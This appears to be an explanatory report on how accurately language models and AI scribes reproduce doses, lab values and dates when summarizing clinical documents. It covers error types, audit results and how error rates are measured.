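# How accurately language models reproduce numbers when they summarize clinical and technical documents

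## What does it mean for a summary to get a number right?

Large language models now draft clinic notes and summarize medical records, trial reports, company filings and technical manuals. Much of the important information in these documents is numerical, such as doses, laboratory results, dates and measurements. A sentence with a wrong dose can read as smoothly as one with the right dose, and a reader who has only the summary will often have no way to notice the error. Numerical fidelity is the agreement between the quantities in a generated text and those in its source. Judging it requires deciding what counts as part of a quantity and which changes a summary may legitimately make to one.

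Three kinds of system produce such texts. A summarizer generates a shorter text from a written document and an instruction. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, for instance, tested summaries that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 generated from clinicians' notes on 100 emergency department visits. An AI scribe uses speech recognition software to transcribe the audio of a consultation and a language model to draft the clinical note from the transcript, and the clinician then reviews the draft. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a document collection or database for passages relevant to the user's question, adds them to the model's input, and has the model write an answer from them.

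### The parts of a quantity

A number means very little on its own. *CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova et al., 2023), a program that extracts quantities from text, represents each quantity by four components: a value, a unit, a "change" (a bound such as "more than", or a trend such as falling) and a concept (the thing the value is about). In the paper's example sentence, one stock index fell 2% while another gained more than 2%. The value and unit are the same for both indexes, but they moved in opposite directions.

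Medical measurements and doses need more detail than stock indices do. Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI*, write that the interpretation of a biomarker measurement can depend on the body fluid, the assay, the patient group and the timing. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, includes a separate field for a comparator such as "<" or ">" with each quantity, and its *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* marks this field as one that significantly modifies the interpretation of the value. A laboratory reports "<5 µg/L" when the amount is too low for its method to measure, so a summary that gives "5 µg/L" presents an unmeasurable amount as a measured one. HL7's *Dosage* format for prescriptions has separate fields for the dose or dose range, the timing, whether the patient takes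 the drug only as needed, and the maximum dose per period.

A quantity is a value together with its unit, what it measures, and any limit, range, time or frequency attached to it. The advice in the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* can be summarized in one line that contains all of these: paracetamol 500 mg tablets, 1 or 2 per dose, at least 4 hours apart, no more than 8 in 24 hours. The maximum is therefore 8 × 500 mg, or 4 g a day. Each row below changes only one part of this line.

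| Part | Source | Altered version | What the reader now understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | no more than 8 | no more than 18 | The daily ceiling rises from 4 g to 9 g |
| Unit | 500 mg | 500 micrograms | Two tablets contain 1 mg, a thousandth of the real dose |
| Thing measured | 500 mg tablets | 1 g tablets | Eight tablets make 8 g; the NHS limit for 1 g tablets is four a day, one at a time |
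| Range | 1 or 2 per dose | 2 per dose | The smaller dose has gone, though adults under 50 kg may need less |
| Limit | no more than 8 | 8 | A ceiling has become a target |
| Time | in 24 hours | in 12 hours | Sixteen tablets, or 8 g, fit into one day |
| Frequency | at least 4 hours apart | every 4 hours | Six doses a day, which at two tablets each make 6 g |

In the rows for unit, range, limit and frequency, every digit in the altered version also appears in the source. A reader who only looks for the same digits in both texts would accept all four as correct.

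A model can reproduce a number correctly but apply it to the wrong thing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe an example in *NumHG*, a collection of news articles with numbers in their headlines. The story was about a missing man in an Australian town of 11 people. Police were investigating all 11, but the article named only three top suspects. Two of the five models tested wrote headlines calling all 11 top suspects. Automatic scoring counted the number as correct because it matched the one in the journalist's headline.

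Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) define a quantity more narrowly. In *CHI*, a score for errors in summaries, they treat quantities as atomic: a number is either in the source or not, and it can't be "partly correct". This test can detect an invented figure, such as $4.2 billion for a deal that the source puts at $2.8 billion. But under the same rule, the headline about 11 suspects contains no numerical error, and that standard seems to me too lenient for a prescription.

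The broader definition is harder to apply consistently, because people agree less about what a number refers to than about the number itself. Any count of misattached numbers therefore depends partly on who labels them. Almasian and Kazakova each labelled the quantities in 590 news sentences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 1.0 on values, 0.92 on units and 0.85 on bounds and trends. They scored 0.79 on the concept, which was measured with a slightly different statistic. They agreed on every component in only 62% of the annotations.

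### Fidelity and truth

A summary is faithful if it matches its source, whether or not the source is correct. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the material that summarization systems add without support from the source is correct, and argued that it can give useful background. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may contain true additions.

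The case for strictness is stronger for doses. Suppose a discharge letter lists "paracetamol 5000 mg" and the doctor meant 500 mg. A summary that silently changes the figure to 500 mg is accurate but unfaithful. It also hides the misprint from the reader who might have called the ward, while the letter stays in the record. The model could not have determined which dose the doctor intended, since 500 mg and 1,000 mg are both ordinary adult doses. A system that corrects implausible numbers will eventually change an unusual dose that a doctor chose on purpose. A better summary keeps the original figure and adds a visible query.

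If a number in the source is wrong and nobody questions it, a faithful summary will repeat the error. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal for checking figures before a reader sees them, guarantees only that the displayed number matches the record, which may itself be false.

For scribes and RAG systems, whether a number is right also depends on which text counts as the source. If a doctor says "fifteen" and the speech recognition software transcribes it as "fifty", a note with 50 mg matches the transcript but not what the doctor said. A study that compares notes only with transcripts cannot detect this error. Similarly, a RAG system can accurately copy a passage about 1 g tablets when the user asked about 500 mg tablets.

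### Rounding, converting and adding

A faithful summary need not repeat every figure digit for digit. Huang and colleagues had annotators work out how journalists arrived at the numbers in their headlines. In 65% of cases the journalist had copied the number from the article, and in another 17% had turned a word such as "twelve" into digits. Rounding accounted for 3.1%, and addition, subtraction, multiplication and division together for about 5%. One headline reported that gunmen in Mexico had killed 35 people. That number did not appear in the article, which reported 19 deaths in one city and 16 in another.

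A number can be right even if it does not appear in the source. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails. By that definition, the 35 is not a hallucination, because it follows from the article. It is difficult to tell when a derived number no longer follows from its source.

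A summary can correctly add two figures only if they count separate things in the same unit. First-quarter and second-quarter revenue add up to half-year revenue. But if 12 patients in a trial had nausea and 9 had vomiting, it doesn't follow that 21 patients had nausea or vomiting, because some may have had both.

Whether a rounded number counts as correct depends on how it will be used. Solatorio's paper gives the Philippines' growth in 2024 as 5.7% and offers a model's answer of 6% as an example of an error. Later, the paper accepts 6 as a match under a policy that allows rounding to the nearest whole number. Both verdicts are defensible, since someone has to choose and declare the tolerance (the difference a check accepts as a match). For clinical doses, Solatorio suggests exact equality. HL7's *Datatypes* even distinguishes 0.010 from 0.01, because the final zero records how precise the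 value is.

Unit conversion changes the digits and should leave the amount alone. Blood glucose is a good case, because American laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and many other countries use millimoles per litre (mmol/L). A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 mg. To convert 126 mg/dL:

- 126 mg/dL × 10 = 1,260 mg/L, since a litre holds ten decilitres.
- 1,260 mg/L ÷ 180 mg/mmol = 7.0 mmol/L.

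Together, the two steps divide the value by 18, the factor used in the Joslin Diabetes Center's conversion table. This factor works only for glucose. Cholesterol is a heavier molecule and needs a factor of about 38.7. If a model changes the unit but not the value, the error is unit drift. For example, changing "126 mg/dL" to "126 mmol/L" reports a glucose level equal to 2,268 mg/dL, 18 times the real level.

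Rounding can introduce a clinically important error even when the conversion is correct. MSD Manuals' *Diagnostic Criteria for Diabetes Mellitus and Prediabetes* classifies a fasting glucose of 100–125 mg/dL (5.6–6.9 mmol/L) as prediabetes and 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) or higher as diabetes. A reading of 125 mg/dL converts to 6.94 mmol/L. Rounded to one decimal place, this is 6.9 and still in the prediabetes range, but rounding it to 7 puts it in the diabetes range, with an error of less than 1%. Converting a rounded value back can also add error, since 6.9 mmol/L becomes 124 mg/dL instead of the original 125.

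### Per number, per sentence, per note

Researchers count errors in different units, and the choice of unit can change a result more than the choice of model does. If a 25-sentence note contains ten numbers and one is wrong, the error rate is 10% per number, 4% per sentence and 100% per note. A developer improving a system may prefer the per-number rate, which does not depend on the length of the notes. A clinician about to sign a note has more use for the per-note rate, which is the share of notes with at least one error. Omissions, the facts that a summary should include but does not, need a separate denominator because researchers have to look for them in the source.

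A low rate per sentence can go with a high rate per note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found unsupported content of any kind, numerical or not, in 1.47% of the sentences in model-written notes. At that rate a sentence has a 98.53% chance of being clean. If errors strike sentences independently, the chance that all 25 sentences of a note are clean is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 0.69. The share of notes with at least one error is the remainder:

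1 − 0.9853^25 ≈ 0.31

That is 31% of notes. With 10 sentences per note the figure would be 14%, and with 50 it would be 52%.

Real errors are not independent, and when they cluster in the same notes, fewer notes are affected. At 1.47%, a 25-sentence note contains 0.37 wrong sentences on average. That would affect 37% of notes if no note had more than one wrong sentence, but only 12% if wrong sentences always came in threes. Errors in Asgari and colleagues' data did cluster, at least by version of the system, with one of the 18 set-ups producing 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences. The 31% figure assumes independent errors, so it only illustrates the scale of the problem. Finding the actual rate requires counting the notes that contain errors.

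The same arithmetic is a reason to be cautious when comparing published hallucination rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for reported rates. Such studies differ in their models, documents and definitions of error, but changing the denominator alone can raise a system's rate from 1.47% to about 31% for the same output.

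## What kinds of numerical error do models make?

Some numerical errors change a figure, while others copy the figure correctly but change what it refers to. The type of error largely determines how likely a reader is to notice it. The table defines twelve types and gives an invented example of each. A single mistake can belong to several types.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value | The summary gives a different figure from the source | 62 kg becomes 67 kg |
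| Tenfold error | A decimal point moves, or a zero appears or disappears | 0.5 mg becomes 5 mg |
| Digit transposition | Two digits swap places | 68 kg becomes 86 kg |
| Unit drift | The unit changes and the value does not | 50 micrograms becomes 50 mg |
| Misattached number | A number from the source goes to the wrong drug, test, patient, date or table cell | One drug's 20 mg appears beside another drug |
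| Strength confused with dose | The amount in one tablet appears as the amount to take, or the reverse | Two 250 mg tablets become 250 mg |
| Collapsed range | One figure replaces a range | 5–10 mg becomes 10 mg |
| Lost limit or qualifier | A bound, a condition or a word such as "about" disappears | "For 5 days" disappears |
| Vague time made exact | An approximate time becomes a specific date | "Last spring" becomes "April 2025" |
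| Reported value recorded as measured | A patient's own figure appears as a clinical finding | A weight the patient mentioned appears as an examination result |
| Fabricated number | The source neither states nor implies the number | A dose appears for a drug listed without one |
| Omitted number | The summary leaves out a number it should carry | "Metformin" appears without its dose |

Most of the documented cases come from three studies. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from recorded and scripted consultations. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used language models to convert hospital discharge summaries into tables, which doctors then checked against the text. The output is a table rather than a prose summary, but the model still has to interpret each number. In *A Data-Centric Approach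 To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two final-year medical students labeled errors in summaries written for patients.

### Changed digits and units

In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, a patient recalled an HbA1c of about 7.7%, and the scribe's note recorded 7.0%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. Many adults with diabetes have a treatment target of around 7%, so the note makes a patient who is above target appear to have reached it. Both figures are ordinary results, so a doctor who had forgotten the patient's exact words would have no reason to question 7.0%.

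Another scribe recorded a temperature of 37°C as 13.7°C. This error is easy to notice, because a patient that cold could not describe symptoms to a doctor. The paper does not trace the cause, but the scribe worked from audio, so the error may have come from the speech recognition software, since "thirty" sounds much like "thirteen".

Digit transposition can be hard to notice. A patient could plausibly weigh either 68 kg or 86 kg, and doctors calculate some doses from weight. Unit drift, in which the number stays the same but the unit changes, is easier to notice in some cases than in others. The heart drug digoxin comes in doses such as 125 micrograms, or 0.125 mg. A summary that combined the number from the first form with the unit from the second would give 125 mg, and any pharmacist would notice a dose a thousand times too high. But if an 8 mm nodule on a lung scan became 8 cm, the reader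 might miss the error, because that size does occur, though with a very different prognosis.

These examples of transposition and unit drift are invented, because none of the error schemes compared in this section counts either type separately. Fox and colleagues' scheme has a category for drug and code terminology that would include units, but they did not search for such errors and report the category as "not measured". Some unit errors may be in their category for wrong doses, where nobody could tell them apart from changed values. The schemes therefore give no rate for either error in model output, and studies of human typing can't supply one. People swap digits partly because of how their fingers move over a keyboard, and language models generate text differently.

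### Why some ways of writing a dose are dangerous

None of the cases in this section is a clean tenfold error by a model, but such errors are a well-known danger in human practice. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, collects reports of medication errors and publishes a list of notations that people often misread. ISMP warns that a reader who misses the decimal point will read "1.0 mg" as 10 mg and ".5 mg" as 5 mg. It recommends writing "1 mg" and "0.5 mg" instead. The leading zero in "0.5 mg" leads the reader to expect a decimal point even if the point is faint.

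The symbol for microgram can cause a larger error. People have mistaken "µg" for "mg", which multiplies the dose by a thousand, and "mcg" is safer, according to ISMP Canada's *List of Dangerous Abbreviations*. The list also includes ">", which a reader can mistake for a 7, turning a limit into an extra digit. ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024) adds "U" for units, which can look like a zero, so that 4U of insulin becomes 40. It also includes "ng" for nanogram, which people have read as "mg", a unit a million times larger.

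Whether a reader notices a tenfold error depends on the drug. Daily doses of 5 mg and 50 mg are both ordinary for prednisolone, a steroid, so neither looks wrong to a reader who doesn't know the diagnosis.

Decimal points can be lost when software converts a scanned page into text or when a clinician reads a summary in a hurry, even though a language model that receives digital text will not overlook a faint one as a person might. For this reason, ISMP's *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations* applies to electronic text and computer-generated labels as well as handwriting. A summary that changes "1 mg" to "1.0 mg" is easier to misread, although the value is the same and a program comparing the two amounts will find no error.

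The right format also depends on the kind of quantity. Dropping a final zero after the decimal point makes a whole-number dose safer, but in a laboratory result it discards precision that HL7's format preserves. A system that applies one rule to every number in a record will therefore format either the doses or the laboratory results incorrectly.

### Correct digits with the wrong meaning

The software around a model, as well as the model itself, can attach a number to the wrong item. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, tested a phone app that extracts drugs from photographs of prescriptions. A small language model listed each drug with its dose, frequency and duration. To remove invented or misplaced numbers, a fixed rule then replaced the model's frequency and duration with values found within 50 characters of the drug's name. But on a prescription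 with several drugs, the 50 characters could run into the next line, and the app could give one drug another drug's instructions. In a test on 15 made-up prescriptions, the rule introduced 7 of the 8 dosing errors on correctly named drugs.

Errors like these are hard to notice because every number appears in the source, as in the headline about 11 suspects. A reader can find the mistake only by checking which drug each number belongs to.

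A model can also copy the digits correctly but confuse a drug's strength with its dose. One of the scribes halved a paracetamol dose this way, recording up to two 500 mg tablets as 500 mg. Schwethelm and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a discharge summary listed a calcium and vitamin D tablet with "500 mg(1,250mg)" of calcium. Both figures describe the same tablet, which contains 1,250 mg of calcium carbonate. That compound is 40% calcium by weight, so the tablet supplies 500 mg of calcium. The model recorded 500 mg as the strength and 1,250 mg as the dose. Anyone who took the two fields literally would give two and a half tablets (1,250 ÷ 500), and a reader who did not know the product would have trouble noticing the error.

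The same dataset includes a range reduced to its upper figure. The source prescribed 40–80 mg of simethicone, a remedy for trapped wind, up to four times a day as needed. The model entered 40–80 mg as the strength and 80 mg as the dose. The doctors who checked the case labelled it "ambiguous" rather than an error, because the source does not make clear whether the range describes the product or the amount to take. Still, the dose field does not show that the patient could take 40 mg. This matters little for simethicone, but if a model recorded only the upper figure for an opioid prescribed at 5–10 mg, the dose field would omit the option of starting at 5 mg.

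Omitting a limit on the number of doses can do more harm. One patient's instructions were to take a single 40 mg tablet of furosemide, a drug that makes the body pass more urine, "ONCE (Once) for 1 doses". The model recorded one tablet a day with no end date. Many patients take furosemide every day, so the incorrect entry looks like a routine prescription.

### Uncertain information recorded as fact

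Patients often describe times loosely, and scribes sometimes replace their words with exact dates. In one recording a patient said that the pain "started yesterday", and the note gave the start date as August 9, 2026. The software had calculated this from the day on which Fox and colleagues played the recording. In a clinic, a scribe that knows the date of the visit could convert "yesterday" correctly. Fox and colleagues counted these cases whether or not the arithmetic was correct, because the note presented a calculated date as something the patient had said. This standard is strict, since a date that follows from the conversation and the date of the visit is a derived number, like the 35 deaths in the headline about Mexico.

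A second case is harder to defend. The model changed "last December" to December 2025, although the patient never gave a year and the patient's stated age contradicted the year in the note. Fox and colleagues expect clinicians to overlook such errors because an exact date looks like careful record-keeping, but they did not test this.

The temperature of 13.7°C contained a second error of this kind. The patient had taken it at home, but the note listed it among the vital signs, where a reader expects measurements made during the visit. A doctor who corrected the impossible value to 37°C would leave this error in place and make it much harder to see. A later reader might take the entry as evidence that the clinic had checked for fever. The HbA1c case has the same problem. Besides changing a digit, the model dropped the word "about" and presented a figure from the patient's memory as a definite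 result.

### Invented and missing numbers

In an example from Hegselmann and colleagues, a model invented a dose. The researchers wrote a synthetic hospital record in which a doctor suggested increasing the patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, after discharge, but the record gave no dose. The model's summary told the patient to increase it "to 1000mg twice a day". The error is hard to notice because this is a common metformin dose, and a patient who has only the summary might follow it. The model was Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, which the researchers had trained further on 100 summaries by doctors, so the example shows the type of error, not how often current models make it.

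Whether a detail counts as fabricated depends on what the source implies. Under Hegselmann and colleagues' labelling rules, a summary can include "Plavix 75 mg daily" when the record has only "Plavix 75 mg", because 75 mg is a common daily dose of this anti-clotting drug. The same rules count "daily" as an error for amitriptyline, an antidepressant, when the record gives no interval. Annotators therefore need to know how a drug is usually taken to judge whether a frequency is invented.

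Readers can detect an omitted number only by checking the source or knowing what should be there. In one of Schwethelm and colleagues' cases, the model left out a whole entry for sliding-scale insulin, whose dose depends on the patient's current blood glucose. People also disagree about which omissions matter. When one scribe's note left out a metformin dose, an AI reviewer thought the audit should have counted it as an error, while a physician who co-wrote the paper thought it fair not to.

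### How error schemes classify numbers

Researchers usually sort errors by what happened to the information, such as whether the model added, altered or omitted it. Few schemes also record whether the error involved a number. Fox and colleagues use four top-level classes taken from earlier work on patient safety: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Under "wrong output", wrong doses and measurements form one subcategory and wrong times another. But the group of errors that includes the 13.7°C temperature falls under "addition", together with findings from examinations that never took place. Other audits use broader classes. According to Fox and colleagues, a study of five scribe platforms by Anderson and colleagues uses a single class, "commission", for both added and altered content.

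Schwethelm and colleagues have no separate class for numbers. The three prescription errors from their dataset described above received three different labels: "ambiguous" for the simethicone range, "clinically altered meaning" for the calcium dose, and "incorrect attribute" for the furosemide. "Incorrect attribute" also covers fields that contain no numbers, such as the category of a past illness. Ambiguous items do not count towards the accuracy figures, so the collapsed simethicone range does not affect them.

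Hegselmann and colleagues use the label "unsupported number" for only some numerical errors. Suppose a summary states that doctors increased a pacemaker's rate to 50. If the record gives no rate, the error is an "unsupported number", but if the record gives a rate of 40, it is a "contradicted fact". An invented drug dose is an "unsupported medication", and an invented duration is an "unsupported time".

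Because of these rules, the share of errors that are numerical can't be calculated from the published totals. In 100 model-written summaries, the annotators marked 114 errors, of which only 3 were "unsupported numbers". Another 19 were medication errors, time errors or contradicted facts, any of which could involve a number. The numerical share could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. It could be higher, because annotators used "unsupported word" for passages that mixed several kinds of error, or lower, because the number label also covers words such as "another". The labels are uncertain too, since both annotators independently marked only 59% of the errors and chose the same type for 56% of those.

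Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) separate numerical errors more clearly in *When Rubrics Fail*. A "dosage error" is a wrong amount, frequency, timing or schedule, and a "threshold error" is a wrong cut-off or target, such as a blood pressure of 135/85 where the correct target is 130/80. But they planted these errors in answers to medical questions to test automatic grading, so their counts don't show how often models make such mistakes unprompted. They also judge answers against medical knowledge rather than a source document, so their scheme has no category for a medically correct dose copied from the wrong line.

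Researchers cannot convert a published hallucination rate, such as Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% of sentences, into a rate of numerical errors without rechecking the labelled examples. Future studies could avoid this by giving each error two labels, one for what went wrong and one for the part of the quantity it affected. The furosemide case would then be labelled as an alteration of frequency and duration, and researchers could count it with other dosing errors however else their scheme classified it.

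## How often do AI scribes write a wrong dose or measurement?

Studies of AI scribes usually count all errors together, so few figures exist for wrong doses and measurements alone. The closest figure comes from Fox and colleagues, who in August 2026 counted verified errors in 565 notes from three commercial products. They verified 37 errors in doses or measured values, in at most 6.5% of the notes. A more lenient reviewer would probably have accepted two or three times as many. Most other reports about scribes concern wrong drug names rather than wrong amounts.

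### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues tested three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C, on 142 consultations. In 57 of these, British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received a written transcript and produced two versions of each note, so it accounts for half of the 565 notes. No product had access to a patient record.

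Language models did most of the counting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error in each of eleven searches and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each of those with the full note and transcript and tried to refute it, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. The three models upheld 618 errors, about one in ten of those reviewed.

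These findings affected 177 notes, or 31.3%. That share is close to the 31% calculated earlier from Asgari and colleagues' sentence rate, but only by coincidence, because the census also counts omissions.

The 31.3% rate depends on the mix of consultations. Verified errors appeared in 43.4% of notes for the British recordings but only 13.5% of notes for ten invented consultations without deliberate traps. The rate also includes names, sexes and dates that the software filled in without support. A product connected to a patient record might have avoided many of these errors, and excluding them lowers the rate to 24.8%.

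Several searches could report the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates do not inflate the share of affected notes, because each note counts once however many findings it contains.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which candidates the panel had accepted. A physician who co-wrote the paper upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12. Most of the findings therefore seem to be real errors, although the clinicians checked only 33 of the 618.

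### Doses, laboratory values and dates

The search for wrong doses and measured values produced 115 candidates, and the panel upheld 37 of them (32.2%), the highest share for any kind of error. Fox and colleagues say this is because a reviewer can tell whether a number is wrong by looking at the text, but has to judge what the note should have contained to decide whether a missing fact is an error.

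The 37 findings affected at most 37 of the 565 notes, or 6.5%, and fewer if some notes contained more than one. This figure covers only what that one search found. It excludes missing doses, which were counted as omissions, and any wrong doses that only the open-ended search found, which would be counted elsewhere because the rules for sorting that search's results had no category for doses. The paper does not report how many doses and measurements the notes contained, so the 37 findings can't be converted into an error rate per number.

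Fox and colleagues also grouped the findings by how similar their descriptions were, regardless of which search produced them. Four of the 17 groups are mainly about measurements or dates.

| Group of findings | Findings | Consultations | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes laboratory values altered or given a different origin | 21 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Unmeasured or altered values recorded as vital signs | 13 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
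| Relative times such as "yesterday" turned into calendar dates | 44 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| A calendar year invented for a vague date | 21 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 9 |

The first group includes the HbA1c result that changed from about 7.7% to 7.0%. In Fox and colleagues' automatic grading, 16 of the group's 21 findings were serious enough to plausibly affect treatment or safety. All three products made errors of this kind. The findings come from only four consultations and at most 16 notes. If the census's average ratio of findings to distinct errors applies here, the 21 findings represent about nine mistakes. That is too few to estimate how often scribes misreport laboratory results in a diabetes clinic, and Fox and colleagues decline to give a rate.

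The 21 findings can't be added to the 37 either, because some findings may be in both counts. At least nine of the 37 belong to another group, which covers allergies and medication lists and includes the halved paracetamol dose described earlier.

Dates account for more findings than laboratory values do, but most seem less dangerous. The panel rated only 2 of the 44 converted dates as highly important.

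### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the instruction given to the reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, changing only the instruction. The original instruction told the model to refute a candidate if it could defensibly do so, and to reject it when uncertain. The new one told it to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

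| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Share of the 1,295 | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of accepted candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. A company could therefore accurately report that the same output has errors in about a quarter of notes or in nearly all of them, depending on the standard it states.

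The count of numerical errors probably depends less on how strict the reviewer is than the counts of most other errors do. In every category with enough sampled candidates, including doses and measured values, the lenient reviewer upheld between 63.0% and 94.3% of them. Applied to all 115 dose and measurement candidates, those shares would give between 72 and 108 findings instead of 37, or about two to three times as many. For text under the wrong heading, the share upheld rose about twentyfold, from 4.3% to 88.5%. A strict reviewer can more easily excuse a misplaced sentence as a matter of style than a dose of 500 mg where the doctor said 1,000 mg.

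Neither standard gives the true error rate, but some evidence suggests that clinicians' own standard is closer to the lenient one. The two clinicians also saw 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

Studies by companies that make scribes show similar effects. According to Fox and colleagues, one company's rate of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. An implied "daily", as in the earlier Plavix example, might or might not count as such an inference. Another company reported that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

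NHS England tells organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues found no accompanying standard for measuring it. Two suppliers could both comply and still provide error rates that a hospital cannot compare, so buyers need to know which standard each supplier used.

### Rates per sentence and shares of errors

Asgari and colleagues found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). The sentences came from 450 notes, produced in 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. The researchers varied the instructions and the steps the system used to produce a note. Two doctors checked each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. They judged that 84 of the unsupported sentences could change a diagnosis or treatment.

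At most 191 of the 450 notes (42%) contained an unsupported sentence. The paper divides the errors into invented facts, wrongly negated facts, unsupported causes and mixed-up contexts, with no separate category for numbers or medication. Errors judged capable of affecting care were most common in the plan section, which usually lists new prescriptions, but that does not show how many involved a dose.

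In the same study, omissions were about nine times as common as unsupported content. The doctors found 3.8 omitted sentences per note (1,712 ÷ 450) and 0.42 sentences with unsupported content (191 ÷ 450). The study's omission rate of 3.45% is only a little more than twice its rate of unsupported content because omissions are counted as a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, while unsupported content is counted as a share of the sentences in the notes, which are much shorter.

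In one of the study's more successful prompts, the researchers told the model to preserve any quantities in the transcript and to list each drug with its dose and frequency. Compared with an earlier prompt, unsupported statements that could affect care fell from 4 to 1, and omissions that could affect care fell from 24 to 10. The researchers also changed several other instructions and did not count numerical errors separately, so it is unclear whether the instruction about quantities helped.

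The study tested only a 2023 version of GPT-4, and its authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe. In one experiment, clinicians also wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes contained slightly more unsupported statements than the model's notes but fewer omissions. The census has no such comparison, so it can't show whether a scribe is more or less likely than a doctor to write a wrong dose.

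Audits with simulated visits are no more specific about doses. Fox and colleagues summarize one by Biro and colleagues, in which trainee doctors read scripted visits to two commercial products. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. A changed dose would normally be classed as "wrong output", which made up 6% of 66 errors for one product and 10% of 61 for the other, or about ten errors in total. That class covers any incorrect statement, numerical or not.

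Anderson and colleagues played 14 simulated visits to five platforms and found that omissions made up 76.3% of the errors, compared with 23.1% in the census. This difference doesn't show that the newer products omit less, because Fox and colleagues' panel rejected omissions much more often than wrong doses. Fox and colleagues also compared the share of notes with an omission, and their 15.4% was close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found in a pilot with real patients.

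A scribe can also make many dose errors even if they are a small share of all its errors. If a scribe makes 100 errors and 5 are wrong doses, the share is 5%. If a new version makes 20 errors but still gets the same 5 doses wrong, the share rises to 25%, although no more patients have a wrong dose in their notes.

### Wrong drugs in Ontario and England

The most widely reported test of scribes took place before Ontario's government approved 20 products for doctors to buy. The province's procurement agency gave every supplier the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes the suppliers sent back, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine added information that was not in the recordings,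 and 17 left out important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

The 60% figure is the share of suppliers whose product named the wrong drug at least once, so the share of notes with the error may be lower. If each supplier submitted one note per recording, between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes contained the error. Since all the products worked from the same recordings, one drug name that was hard to hear could account for all twelve failures. The test shows that many products can make this mistake, but two recordings are too few to estimate how often it happens in practice.

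The test may also have overstated the products' accuracy. Suppliers generated the notes on their own premises, with no one watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed a recording several times and chosen the best result. A product could win approval with a score of zero for accuracy, which counted for only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for a business presence in Ontario.

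The Auditor General gives no figure for wrong doses. A note that names the wrong drug can also attach a correctly copied dose to it. The published results do not show how many of the twelve products also recorded a dose for the wrong drug, or whether any changed an amount.

Physicians have objected that the test is out of date. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop an AI scribe, said in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026) that the test took place in 2024, when models were much less accurate. He added that doctors remain responsible for checking each note. Will Falk, a consultant, made similar criticisms in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

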